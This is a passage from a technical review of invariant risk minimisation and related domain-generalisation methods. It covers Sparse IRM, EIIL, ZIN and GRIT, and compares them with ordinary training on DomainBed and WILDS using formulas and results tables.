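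The theorem covers linear classifiers and proves only that such problems exist. Wald and colleagues expect it to extend to nonlinear models but leave that to future work. The theorem does rule out a general guarantee for invariance methods that always fit the training data perfectly.

Their own method has two stages, each using half the data:

1. Compute a separate classifier for each environment, such as $w_1$ and $w_2$ above.
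2. On the other half, choose how much weight to give each classifier's output, subject to an invariance constraint. In the version they analyse, the average score of the positive examples must be the same in both environments.

The second stage fits only two weights, too few to memorise the examples, so the constraint still reveals a dependence on $\mu_s$. With unlimited data, the constraint forces the weights into the ratio that cancels $\mu_s$, as in the second row of the table.

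In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, IRMv1, V-REx, CORAL and group DRO did better than ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew and the methods began to fit every example, their worst-case accuracy approached ERM's, and IRM's became almost identical to it. The two-stage method still learned robust classifiers.

### Keeping the penalty alive

Lin and colleagues' Bayesian IRM replaces the single final classifier with a probability distribution over classifiers, estimating one distribution from the pooled data and one from each environment. The penalty measures how much better classifiers drawn from an environment's own distribution fit that environment than classifiers drawn from the pooled distribution do. Because the penalty averages over many nearby classifiers, it is harder to drive to zero by memorising the training data, even if a single classifier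 can fit all of it perfectly.

To save computation, the method obtains each environment's distribution by taking one gradient step from the pooled distribution. It also uses the same random numbers for both draws, so most of the sampling noise cancels. Training took 1.5 times as long as with IRMv1 for the small network and 1.1 times as long for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

On Colored MNIST with 10,000 images, Bayesian IRM had a training accuracy of 66.7% and a test accuracy of 66.4%, so it had neither memorised the labels nor relied much on colour. It gained less on a harder test that combines a photograph (the invariant feature) with a handwritten digit (the spurious feature). Its accuracy there was 59.3%, compared with 52.3% for the best earlier invariance method and 83.7% for ERM on data without the spurious feature.

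Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, limit the size of the network instead. They show that if a linear model has more features than there are training examples, using all of them brings the IRMv1 objective to zero. Minimising the objective then does not favour the invariant features, regardless of how many environments there are or how they differ. If the spurious and random features alone outnumber the examples, a model can reach zero without using any invariant features.

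Sparse IRM allows only a fixed number of connections to be active at any time during training. Each connection has a probability of being active, and training adjusts these probabilities along with the weights. An earlier method trained the full network first and then removed connections. Zhou and colleagues object that the full network may by then rely entirely on spurious and random features, so that pruning permanently discards the invariant ones.

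The Sparse IRM paper reports accuracy gains of up to 29% over earlier methods. It argues that a small network has no room for the many spurious and random features, so it must use the few invariant ones. This explains why the network can't memorise the data, but not why it drops colour, a single simple feature that fits easily into a small network. The invariance penalty still has to remove colour, and sparsity helps by keeping the penalty from vanishing. *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* (2025) claims to give the first correct analysis of Sparse IRM for finite samples.

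### Too strong at the start, too weak later

Even with unlimited data, gradient descent may not reach the invariant solution. Suppose that a network can use only the digit's shape in Colored MNIST and outputs $b$ or $-b$. With labels of 1 and −1, shape right 75% of the time and squared loss, the IRMv1 objective in each environment is

$$1 - b + b^2 + 4\lambda\, b^2\left(b - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

The best invariant predictor has $b = 0.5$, where the penalty is zero. But the penalty is also zero at $b = 0$, and for any $\lambda$ above 8 the training objective has a local maximum between the two. An untrained network typically starts with outputs near zero. With $\lambda = 100{,}000$, gradient descent from there stops at $b \approx 0.000005$, so the penalty keeps the network from using a perfectly invariant feature, and the loss is almost the same as if the network always output zero.

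Ordinary training before the penalty takes effect gets past this hill, but it also teaches the network to use colour. If the penalty is then too weak or takes effect after the network has memorised the data, the network stays close to the ERM solution.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, calculate how the solution changes as a penalty grows stronger. Their basic model has a single feature and two weights, $w$ and $\theta$, whose product $\beta$ is the feature's effect on the output. Let $a$ be the strength of the feature's relation to the label, $\gamma$ how much the feature varies between environments, $\mu$ the weight decay and $m$ the curvature of the training loss. Training then ends at

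$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\left\{0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\right\}}{m + \lambda_4\gamma},$$

where $\lambda_2$ is the strength of a penalty on the square of $w$ and $\lambda_4$ the strength of a penalty on the square of the product $w\theta$.

The first penalty can remove a feature completely. For a spurious feature with $a = 0.7$, $\gamma = 1$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $m = 1$, $\beta$ is zero once $\lambda_2$ reaches 4.8. A more stable feature with $a = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ is removed only at $\lambda_2 = 24$, so any value between the two removes only the spurious feature. The second penalty only shrinks the spurious feature's $\beta$, to 0.10 at $\lambda_4 = 5$ and 0.006 at $\lambda_4 = 100$.

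According to Wang and colleagues, matching the means and covariances of the features acts like the first penalty, while V-REx and Fishr act mainly like the second. IRM starts like the second, but its higher-order terms can make the use of a feature rise and fall as the penalty grows, or drop sharply when the penalty is strong. The penalty in the formula for $b$ above has the same structure. It expands to $\lambda(b^2 - 4b^3 + 4b^4)$, and when $b$ is near zero, the $b^2$ term pushes every output down, whether or not the feature is invariant.

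Their experiments with small linear and ReLU networks showed the same broad patterns. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties damaged stable features sooner, because chance differences between samples made those features look unstable. But the theory only describes where training ends for a few identifiable features. By design, it doesn't cover how a network discovers features, so it can't be used to predict which penalty strength will work in a large network.

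*Rich Feature Construction* (2022) found that the loss often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one, and it proposes a better starting point for training. The method trains a network in several rounds, each designed to prevent it from relying on the features found in earlier rounds. It then trains one network to represent all of these features and applies the invariance penalty starting from that network. On Colored MNIST, the first round would find colour. If the second round must do well both on images where colour predicts the label and on images where it misleads, shape is the better choice, since it is right 75% of the time in both groups. This starting point helped six invariance methods on Colored MNIST.

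In *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2023) change the optimisation instead. Their method treats the training loss and the invariance penalties as separate goals and looks for a solution where none can improve without making another worse. It also combines the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, which removes the failure in the two-bit model from the fifth section. When IRMv1's condition holds there, half the mean squared error equals $\tfrac12(1 - \mathbb{E}[fY])$. V-REx requires this to be the same in both environments, which is possible only if the weight on colour is zero. But combining the penalties does not help a network that has memorised its training data, because both penalties are then zero.

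### Is only the last layer at fault?

A competing explanation is that ordinary training already learns the invariant features and only the final classifier uses them badly. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) gives this some theoretical support by analysing a linear classifier on one invariant and one spurious feature, trained by ERM with weight decay and unlimited data. If the invariant feature is always right, the classifier gives the spurious feature some weight but makes no mistakes in any environment. If the invariant feature is noisy, the classifier follows the spurious feature whenever the spurious feature is right more often in training. In Colored MNIST, ERM would therefore follow colour even if the rest of the network had extracted both features perfectly.

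Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, keep the features of an ERM network and train a new last layer on data without the spurious correlation. In the cow example, a classifier fitted to the pooled photographs gives shape a weight of $\log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ and background a weight of $\log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73$, so it follows background when the two disagree. If half the animals of each kind in the new data stand in pasture, background no longer predicts the animal, and retraining reduces its weight to zero while leaving the weight on shape at 1.39.

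This method needs far less computation than training a whole network, but someone has to know that background is the spurious feature and collect or label pictures accordingly. IRM needs only a record of which country each picture came from. Comparing the two methods therefore also means comparing how much information each one is given.

Invariance training can fail even with good features if the last layer can memorise the training data. Wald and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. They trained only a linear classifier, using random combinations of features from a fixed, pretrained network. A penalty on the difference in missed waterbirds between the two backgrounds worked with few features but stopped working at about 1,000, when the classifier began to fit every training example. In their two-stage method, the same penalty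 reduced the gap by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. The second stage reused the training data, so the benefit came from having only two weights to fit rather than from fresh data.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, also keep the features ERM learned, but do not need to know which are spurious. Their method uses labelled data from several environments and rescales the features in each so that all environments have the same covariance. It then fits one linear classifier to the rescaled features, constrained so that the average input in each environment favours no class. For a new environment, it can estimate the rescaling from unlabelled data or, if there is none, use the average of the training environments.

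This corrects for differences in how environments scale and mix their features, but it may not handle a correlation that reverses. In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with squared loss, the method would weight colour at 0.77 and shape at 0.56 in the test environment, even with the correct rescaling. Its predictions would follow colour whenever the two disagree, and would be right only 10% of the time.

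## Can the method work without labelled environments?

Many datasets have no record of which environment each example came from, often because someone merged several sources without keeping track of them. A learner could try to split the pooled data into environments, but most splits are useless or harmful.

A random split is useless because, as in the cow example, each feature is about equally accurate in both halves. In the pooled training data of Colored MNIST, shape is 75% accurate and colour 85%. If we split this data by label, the label is always 1 in one half and always 0 in the other, so no feature has the same relation to the label in both. Splitting by colour, which is an effect of the label, is also harmful. When the shape indicates label 1, the label is 1 for 94% of red images but only 35% of green ones, so shape looks unstable. Colour passes IRM's test because each colour occurs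 in only one half, so its relation to the label can't be compared across halves. A useful split has to change how colour relates to the label without changing how shape does.

### Splitting on a model's mistakes

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the mistakes of an ordinary model to find such a split. Their method, EIIL, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model $f$, usually with ERM.
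2. Keep $f$ fixed and find the two environments in which it violates invariance most.
3. Train a new model on these environments with IRM or group DRO.

In the second step, each of the $N$ training examples has a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$. Gradient ascent adjusts these probabilities to increase a version of the IRMv1 penalty:

$$\max_q\ \sum_e \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w \cdot f(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right\rVert$$

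If the reference model uses only colour, larger outputs would lower its loss on images whose colour matches the label and raise it on the others, so the penalty is highest when the two groups are in separate environments. Colour is then right 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. In the original environments, colour is right 80% and 90% of the time, which is a much weaker contrast. EIIL reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM. The standard deviations for EIIL and IRM were 2.7 and 2.3 points, so the two methods did about equally well.

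For large datasets, Creager and colleagues give a faster rule that groups examples by the reference model's output and separates the labels within each group. Several splits satisfy this rule equally well, including the split by label, which destroys every invariance. The gradient version avoids that split on Colored MNIST because the colour model is 85% accurate for both labels, so rescaling its outputs would not lower the loss in either half.

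The method also helped on Waterbirds, where only 56 training images show a waterbird on land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%. Group DRO, which used the true group labels, reached 84.6%. On CivilComments, where models classify online comments as toxic or not, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, the researchers tuned all methods on CivilComments using worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

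### When the reference model learns the right feature

EIIL depends on the reference model relying on the spurious feature. If only 5% of the labels in Colored MNIST were wrong, shape would match the label 95% of the time and colour 85%, so the reference model would mainly follow shape. The second step would then separate the images by whether their shape matches the label. Shape would match the label 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, while colour would match it 85% of the time in both, so invariance training would discard shape and keep colour.

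Creager and colleagues confirmed this by varying the share of wrong labels. Above 20%, EIIL matched or beat IRM. Between 10% and 20%, it did worse than IRM but better than ERM, and below 10% it failed while ERM did well. EIIL worked at every noise level when its reference model was hand-coded to use only colour, but building such a model requires knowing that colour is spurious.

EIIL can find a useful split even when its reference model is accurate on average, as it did on Waterbirds, where ERM's average accuracy was 97.3%. EIIL worked better there with a partly trained reference model, probably because networks first learn easy features such as the background.

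### Alternating between splits and features

Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) repeats the split into environments as the model improves. In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021) motivate the method with an example that suggests even correct environment labels may be too coarse. The example uses photographs of cats and dogs from two sources. In both sources, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. One photographer's signature appears mostly with cats in one source and mostly with dogs in the other. Comparing the sources reveals that the signature is spurious, but not that the background is. To discover that the background is spurious, the learner would have to separate the usual 90% from the unusual 10% within each source.

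Heterogeneous risk minimisation (HRM) starts by treating every feature as variable, then alternates between two steps. It clusters the examples by how the label depends on the variable features. It then selects the features whose relation to the label is the same in every cluster, and treats the rest as variable in the next clustering. Liu and colleagues assume that the relation between the variable features and the label can change arbitrarily between environments. HRM selects from the raw inputs, and *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends it to features derived from a neural network.

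### Why pooled data alone is not enough

Both methods need an assumption about which features are spurious, because the pooled data can't settle the question. Suppose that two binary features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each match the label 80% of the time and make their errors independently. Two different processes could have produced this data, each with two environments of equal size:

| Process | Accuracy of $X_1$ in the two environments | Accuracy of $X_2$ in the two environments | Invariant feature |
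|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% and 80% | 70% and 90% | $X_1$ |
| B | 70% and 90% | 80% and 80% | $X_2$ |

Whichever process produced the data, after pooling both features are right in 64% of examples, only $X_1$ in 16%, only $X_2$ in 16% and neither in 4%. An algorithm given only inputs and labels therefore has no basis for returning different predictors in the two cases, however much data it has.

Suppose the spurious feature is right only 10% of the time in a new environment. A predictor that follows $X_1$ is 80% accurate if process A produced the data and 10% accurate if B did. However a predictor settles disagreements between the features, its accuracies under A and B add up to 90% as long as it accepts their shared answer when they agree, so at least one is 45% or lower. With environment labels, the learner could tell A from B just by checking which feature's accuracy changed between environments.

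Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version. For any pooled distribution that contains spurious features, some other process could produce the same distribution while making at least one of those features invariant. They also built MCOLOR, a version of Colored MNIST that keeps the pooled relations between shape, colour and label but swaps the roles of shape and colour. In MCOLOR, colour is 85% accurate in both training environments, while shape is 80% accurate in one and 70% in the other. The table gives test accuracy in percent after the spurious feature's relation to the label reverses.

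| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (shape invariant) | MCOLOR (colour invariant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| EIIL | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| ERM on the invariant feature alone | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

EIIL discards colour in both datasets because colour is the stronger feature and the reference model relies on it. It therefore succeeded on Colored MNIST because it assumes that the stronger feature is spurious, which happened to be true there. The theorem means that pooled data can't confirm this assumption, but it doesn't rule out methods of this kind, since the assumption may be reasonable for a particular problem.

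### Time, place and other records

A record of when or where someone collected each example can restore what pooling lost. Let $Z$ be such a record, $\rho(Z)$ a division of the data based on it, and $H(Y \mid \cdot)$ the uncertainty that remains about the label. Lin and colleagues require two conditions:

- For the invariant features $X_v$, every division satisfies $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$. Once the invariant features are known, $Z$ adds nothing about the label.
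- For each spurious feature $X_s$, some division makes $H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z))$ smaller than $H(Y \mid X_s)$ by a fixed amount. The relation between $X_s$ and the label therefore changes with $Z$.

In the two-feature problem, the date would satisfy both conditions if one environment came from last year and the other from this year. The label, its direct causes and its effects would violate the first condition. A number that identifies each example would also violate it, because the examples could then be divided in any way, including by whether shape matches the label. EIIL can also divide them in any way, since it assigns each example separately.

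Under some further assumptions, the two conditions are sufficient for the method, ZIN, to select the invariant features, and Lin and colleagues show that violating either one can make it fail. The proofs cover feature selection and linear representations but not general neural networks. ZIN trains a small network to divide the data by $Z$ so that separate classifiers for each group outperform a shared one by as much as possible, while the main model learns features for which separate classifiers do no better than the shared one.

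In one simulation, a spurious feature was 99.9% accurate in the first half of a period and 70% accurate in the second. ZIN, which used the time of each example, reached a worst-case test accuracy of 85.4%, compared with 85.5% for IRM with the true environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

The choice of record matters on real data. In one task, detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities, smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. With one other annotation as $Z$, such as whether the person looked young, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. With seven annotations it was 67.3%, compared with 75.0% for IRM with gender labels. In another task, classifying land cover in Africa after training on other continents, ZIN was 66.1% accurate with location as $Z$ and 62.5% with climate. Climate helps to predict vegetation directly, which violates the first condition.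 EIIL reached 64.8% without such a record, so a good guess at the environments can work better than an unsuitable record.

### The order of the data

Conditions often change gradually, with no natural boundary between environments. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses only the order in which the data arrived. The method trains a representation in which a distribution-shift detector finds no change across the training sequence. It assumes that the spurious features drift over that sequence and that removing this drift also removes the differences that matter at deployment.

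The detector measures the distance from each example's features to their nearest neighbour among the examples so far, and ranks it against the earlier distances. If the distribution is constant, the ranks are random. An imaginary gambler, whose capital grows when the distribution shifts, bets that the ranks are not random. Without a shift, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the initial stake. The training loss is the ordinary loss plus the average capital multiplied by a weight. To detect correlation shift, the method compares only examples with the same label.

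Majumdar tested the method on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour predicted the label with 90% accuracy in the first half of the sequence and 60% in the second. In the pooled data, colour and shape were both 75% accurate, as in the symmetric problem above, but the method could use the order of the data to tell them apart. It did about as well as IRM, which was given the point at which the change happened. In another experiment, a simulated robot learned from 300 demonstrations to put a block in a bowl while the colours of the table and bowl varied slightly. It then handled much larger colour changes, on which ordinary training failed.

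The evidence is less clear for a two-dimensional problem in which the spurious relation weakened gradually. Majumdar describes the method's accuracy as close to the 75% ceiling, but an appendix reports 63% over five runs with the same penalty weight and sequence length. Other penalty weights gave between 56% and 72%.

The method can also remove too little or too much. The robot's training colours varied only in green and blue, so a representation could remove all of that variation and still fail when red changed. Like feature matching within classes, the label-conditioned detector would penalise a genuine cause, such as smoking, if it became more common over the years.

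### Pairs that differ only in what to ignore

A person who knows what a model should ignore can show it directly, with two pictures of the same bird against different backgrounds. In the two-feature problem, a pair of inputs that differ only in $X_2$ would identify $X_2$ as the feature to ignore. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, learn from such invariant pairs using features from a fixed, pretrained network. If $\delta_j$ is the difference between the features of the two inputs in pair $j$, the method computes

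$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta_j\,\delta_j^\top$$

over $k$ pairs and finds the $r$ directions in which the pairs differ most. It removes these directions from all the features and then trains a classifier on what remains. Two assumptions replace the environment labels. Some linear part of the features must keep the same relation to the label everywhere, and the pairs must vary in all the other directions that matter.

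Real pairs also differ slightly in unintended ways. A penalty on any difference between the two predictions would discourage the model from relying on useful features as well as the background, whereas GRIT removes only the main directions in which pairs differ. With 256 pairs of identical digits in different colours, GRIT raised ERM's test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 17.0% to 67.9%, compared with 57.2% for such a penalty. Pairs also helped when environment labels were available, raising IRMv1 from 59.9% to 70.3%. On Waterbirds, 240 pairs raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 52.7% to 70.1%.

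Adding more pairs of one kind does not make up for having no pairs of another kind. In the UrbanCars training data, both the background and a nearby object are correlated with the type of car. The table shows worst-group accuracy with 256 pairs in total. ERM without pairs reaches 20.4%.

| Pairs with different backgrounds | Pairs with different objects | GRIT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0 | 56.7 |
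| 0 | 256 | 43.8 |
| 128 | 128 | 71.9 |

Bai and colleagues trained with pairs instead of environment labels, but in validation they still used group labels or held-out colour environments to choose settings such as the number of directions to remove.

### Graphs without environment labels

Some methods use no extra information and instead rely on an assumption about the data. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization*, Qiu, Zou and colleagues (2025) classify graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. They assume that the part of the graph that determines the label varies less between environments than the rest. For example, a few groups of atoms may determine a property of many otherwise different molecules.

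Without environment labels, the method can't measure this variation directly. It instead uses the norm, or overall size, of the network's representation, because the norm fell in experiments as the researchers rewired more edges at random. One network selects a fixed share of the edges, commonly half, and another predicts the label from them. The training loss rewards the first network for selecting edges that lead to accurate predictions and a large norm.

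Qiu and colleagues report the best results on most of their benchmarks. On coloured digits converted to graphs, their method reached 55.3% accuracy, compared with 27.8% for ERM. But it reached 49.6% without the reward for a large norm, so most of the improvement came from selecting edges rather than from the proposed measure of invariance. On three other datasets, the reward added 1.2 to 3.9 points.

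The norm may be a useful guide for molecules, where chemists have reason to expect a small set of stable groups. It can't resolve the two-feature problem, because exchanging $X_1$ and $X_2$ leaves the pooled data unchanged. A large norm therefore gives no reason to prefer the invariant feature.

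## Does invariance training beat ordinary training on real data?

Invariance training does not beat ordinary training (ERM) on most of the real datasets that researchers have tested. In the large comparisons of 2020 and 2021, invariance methods rarely beat carefully tuned ERM by more than about a point, and some did much worse. The few newer comparisons that report numbers show similar results. Invariance methods do win in some cases, but some of those gains come from something other than the invariance penalty.

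### The same effort for every method

Before 2020, researchers often tested new methods with their own choice of datasets, networks and tuning, and any of these could explain a better score. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared collection of datasets and code, to remove these differences. For real images, every method starts from the same network, a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, and uses the same random crops, flips and colour changes. For each method and test domain, DomainBed draws 20 random combinations of settings and trains a model with each. It repeats this twice with new settings, starting weights and data splits. The published version compares fourteen methods and involved training 58,000 models.

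Two of the seven datasets contain MNIST digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The other five contain photographs and drawings. Each domain serves in turn as the test environment, and the rest provide the training data. *SWAD* (Cha, Chun and colleagues, 2021) lists the DomainBed scores on the five datasets without MNIST digits, shown here as average test accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Domains | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL | Group DRO |
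|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photos, paintings, cartoons, sketches | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.9 | 86.2 | 84.4 |
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 77.5 | 78.6 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 76.7 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product pictures, photos | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.4 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| Terra Incognita | Four camera-trap locations | 46.1 | 47.6 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | Six styles of picture | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.6 | 41.5 | 33.3 |
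| Average | | 63.3 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 64.5 | 60.7 |

IRM and V-REx fall behind mainly because of DomainNet, where they trail ERM by about 7 points. On the other four datasets, ERM averages 68.9%, V-REx 69.0% and IRM 68.5%. DomainNet is the largest dataset, with 586,575 images in 345 classes, and DomainBed's 5,000 training steps make fewer than two passes over it. Cha and colleagues found that ERM improved from 40.9% to 44.0% on DomainNet with 15,000 steps. The DomainNet scores therefore come from models that had not finished training, which may especially hurt methods whose penalties slow learning.

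Only CORAL, which matches the covariances of the features, has a higher average than ERM in this table. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that over all seven datasets, no method beat ERM by more than one point under any rule for choosing settings, and no improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level. They recommend ERM or CORAL. They also point out that many of the methods can match ERM when the penalty's weight is near zero, because the penalty then has almost no effect. A tie with ERM is therefore not evidence that a penalty helps.

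ERM also did well against results other researchers had published for their own methods. Across four datasets it averaged 81.9%, compared with 81.6% for the best published competitor on each. It scored lower on PACS, with 85.5% against 87.8%. Some of the competitors had used a smaller network, so the comparison doesn't show that their methods have no benefit.

### Choosing a model without test data

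After training 20 models, someone has to choose one. In ordinary machine learning, this is easy because held-out data from the same source predicts performance on the test. In domain generalisation, no such data exists. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compare three rules:

1. Training-domain validation chooses the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the training domains.
2. Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with each combination of settings several times, leaving out a different training domain each time. It chooses the settings with the best average accuracy on the omitted domains and retrains on all of them.
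3. Oracle selection chooses the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the test domain.

They don't consider oracle selection a valid way to compare methods, since it uses data that a real user would not have. They also argue that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings. The first version of their paper shows how much the choice affects accuracy, again in percent.

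| Data | Selection rule | ERM | IRM | CORAL | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Training-domain | 52.0 | 51.8 | 51.7 | 52.0 |
| Colored MNIST | Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 29.9 | 32.2 |
| Colored MNIST | Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 57.6 | 61.2 |
| All seven datasets | Training-domain | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 65.5 |
| All seven datasets | Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 63.9 | 61.8 |
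| All seven datasets | Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.1 | 68.4 |

The Colored MNIST scores are averages over three test domains, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. *Causal Balancing for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives the separate scores under training-domain validation. ERM gets 71.7%, 72.9% and 10.0%, and IRM gets 72.5%, 73.3% and 10.2%. Only the third test shows whether a method ignores colour, because in the other two the training data includes the 10% domain. Colour then matches the label only 45% or 50% of the time in the pooled training data, so even ERM learns shape.

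In that third test, the selection rule puts IRM at a disadvantage because colour is as reliable in the held-out images as in the training images. A network that relies on colour gets about 85% on the validation data, while one that relies on shape gets at most about 75%. Even if one of IRM's 20 models ignores colour, the rule rejects it. Oracle selection raises IRM's average by 18 points because it keeps such a model.

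Leave-one-domain-out validation doesn't solve the problem here, because one of the three domains is reserved for the test and another for validation. Each run therefore trains on a single domain, and IRM with one environment is the same as ERM. This method can even favour settings that learn nothing. If the 90% domain is the test, a network trained only on the 80% domain follows colour and is right about 10% of the time in the 10% domain, while one trained only on the 10% domain learns the reverse association and is right about 20% of the time in the 80% domain. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time in both.

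*How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) gives another reason for the low scores. DomainBed uses batches of fewer than 512 images, far smaller than in the original experiment, which makes invariance harder to learn. But IRM's oracle score suggests that batch size isn't the main obstacle. If IRM stays near 73% in the two easy tests, its oracle average of 70.2% implies about 65% in the hard one, close to the original experiment's 66.9%.

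*Causal Balancing* offers a partial remedy that needs no test data. It trains on balanced batches, which weaken the link between spurious features and labels. With training-domain validation, this raised accuracy in the hard test from 10% to 37.6% for ERM and 57.2% for CORAL, but only to 31.1% for IRM. Even CORAL's result is still far below the 75% achievable from shape alone.

On real data, the choice of validation rule matters less but can still reverse a ranking. In *Cross Domain Generative Augmentation* (2023), IRM scores one point above ERM on VLCS under training-domain validation and 0.9 points below it under leave-one-domain-out validation. The uncertainty for individual VLCS domains is often about a point, so a one-point lead on such a dataset means little. IRM's small lead over ERM in the last row of the table comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages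 70.7% and IRM 69.0%.

Better model selection might improve accuracy more than a better invariance penalty. In the published version of DomainBed, ERM's accuracy was 2.3 points higher with oracle selection than with training-domain validation, while no method beat ERM by more than one point when both used the same selection rule.

Information from the test domain can also affect scores indirectly. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that researchers can narrow the range of settings after seeing test results, before DomainBed's random search begins. They recommend testing each trained model in several new domains, because it is harder to tune one model to all of them. On three domains of the photo dataset NICO++, oracle selection added 1.26 points when each test domain had its own model, but 0.72 points when all three shared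 one.

### Hospitals, camera traps and online comments

Few deployed systems face a change like the one in PACS, where a model might train on photographs, paintings and sketches and then classify cartoons. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in each field to assemble ten datasets with more realistic changes. They included only datasets on which ERM's performance dropped substantially.

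WILDS also addresses the selection problem differently, by providing validation data from environments in neither the training set nor the test set, such as photographs from a third group of camera traps. Someone building a wildlife classifier could collect such data without knowing where the next camera will be.

The table gives the scores for four of the datasets. The ERM column under "familiar data" shows performance without the shift, and the other columns show performance on the shifted test data.

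| Dataset and measure | ERM, familiar data | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| OGB-MolPCBA, average precision (%) | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy (%) | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

In Camelyon17, models must detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that contributed no training data. ERM's accuracy falls 23 points from 93.2% on the training hospitals, and none of the three alternatives does better on the new hospital. However, the standard deviations across runs are between 6 and 8 points, so the order of the four methods is uncertain. Part of the drop may also occur because the new hospital's images are harder to classify.

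The iWildCam dataset contains photographs from 323 camera traps, and models are scored by macro F1, which gives rare species the same weight as common ones. CORAL beats ERM by 1.8 points, but IRM scores less than half as much as ERM. IRM also does much worse than ERM on OGB-MolPCBA, where the task is to predict the biological activity of molecules whose core structure is new to the model. IRM should perform much like ERM when its penalty weight is near zero, so the range of weights that Koh and colleagues tried may explain part of these gaps.

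CivilComments is the only one of the ten datasets where all three alternatives clearly helped. The score is the comment classifier's accuracy on the worst demographic group. Every group also appears in the training data, so the test only changes the emphasis on familiar groups, which is the kind of shift group DRO is designed for. Koh and colleagues attribute the gains of CORAL and IRM to the sampling in their implementation, which draws more examples from minority groups, rather than to the invariance penalties. Group DRO's 70.0% is still far below the average accuracy of 92.2%.

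### Augmentation and pretraining

Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, ask which kind of method helps with which kind of change. They trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets, including Camelyon17 and iWildCam. For each dataset they chose a label and one other attribute, such as an object's shape and colour, and created three kinds of shift:

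- In spurious correlation, the attribute predicts the label in most of the training data but not in the test.
- In low-data drift, some values of the attribute are rare in training.
- In unseen data shift, some values never occur in training, as when a new hospital provides the test images.

Learned augmentation was the most consistent method under spurious correlation. A network called CycleGAN learns to change one attribute of an image while keeping the rest, for example by turning a red square blue. The classifier then trains on both versions, so colour no longer predicts shape. Like IRM, this method needs attribute labels, but it uses them to create the missing examples instead of penalising the model.

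Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift and was among the best methods under unseen data shift. Simple augmentations helped in all three settings if they imitated a change that occurs in practice. Random colour changes were essential on two synthetic datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, whose images show stained cells.

Domain generalisation methods, including IRM, CORAL and domain-adversarial training, gave limited improvements and were rarely much better than simple data augmentation. No method was best everywhere, and results depended even on which attribute was used as the label. On one synthetic dataset, every method generalised perfectly to new shapes when predicting colour, but not to new colours when predicting shape.

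Wiles and colleagues say that their results, unlike DomainBed's, show progress over ERM. The two studies disagree less than this suggests, because Wiles and colleagues treat pretraining and augmentation as methods to compare with a plain network, whereas DomainBed includes both in its ERM baseline on real images. Both find that these general techniques matter more than invariance penalties.

### Averaging the weights

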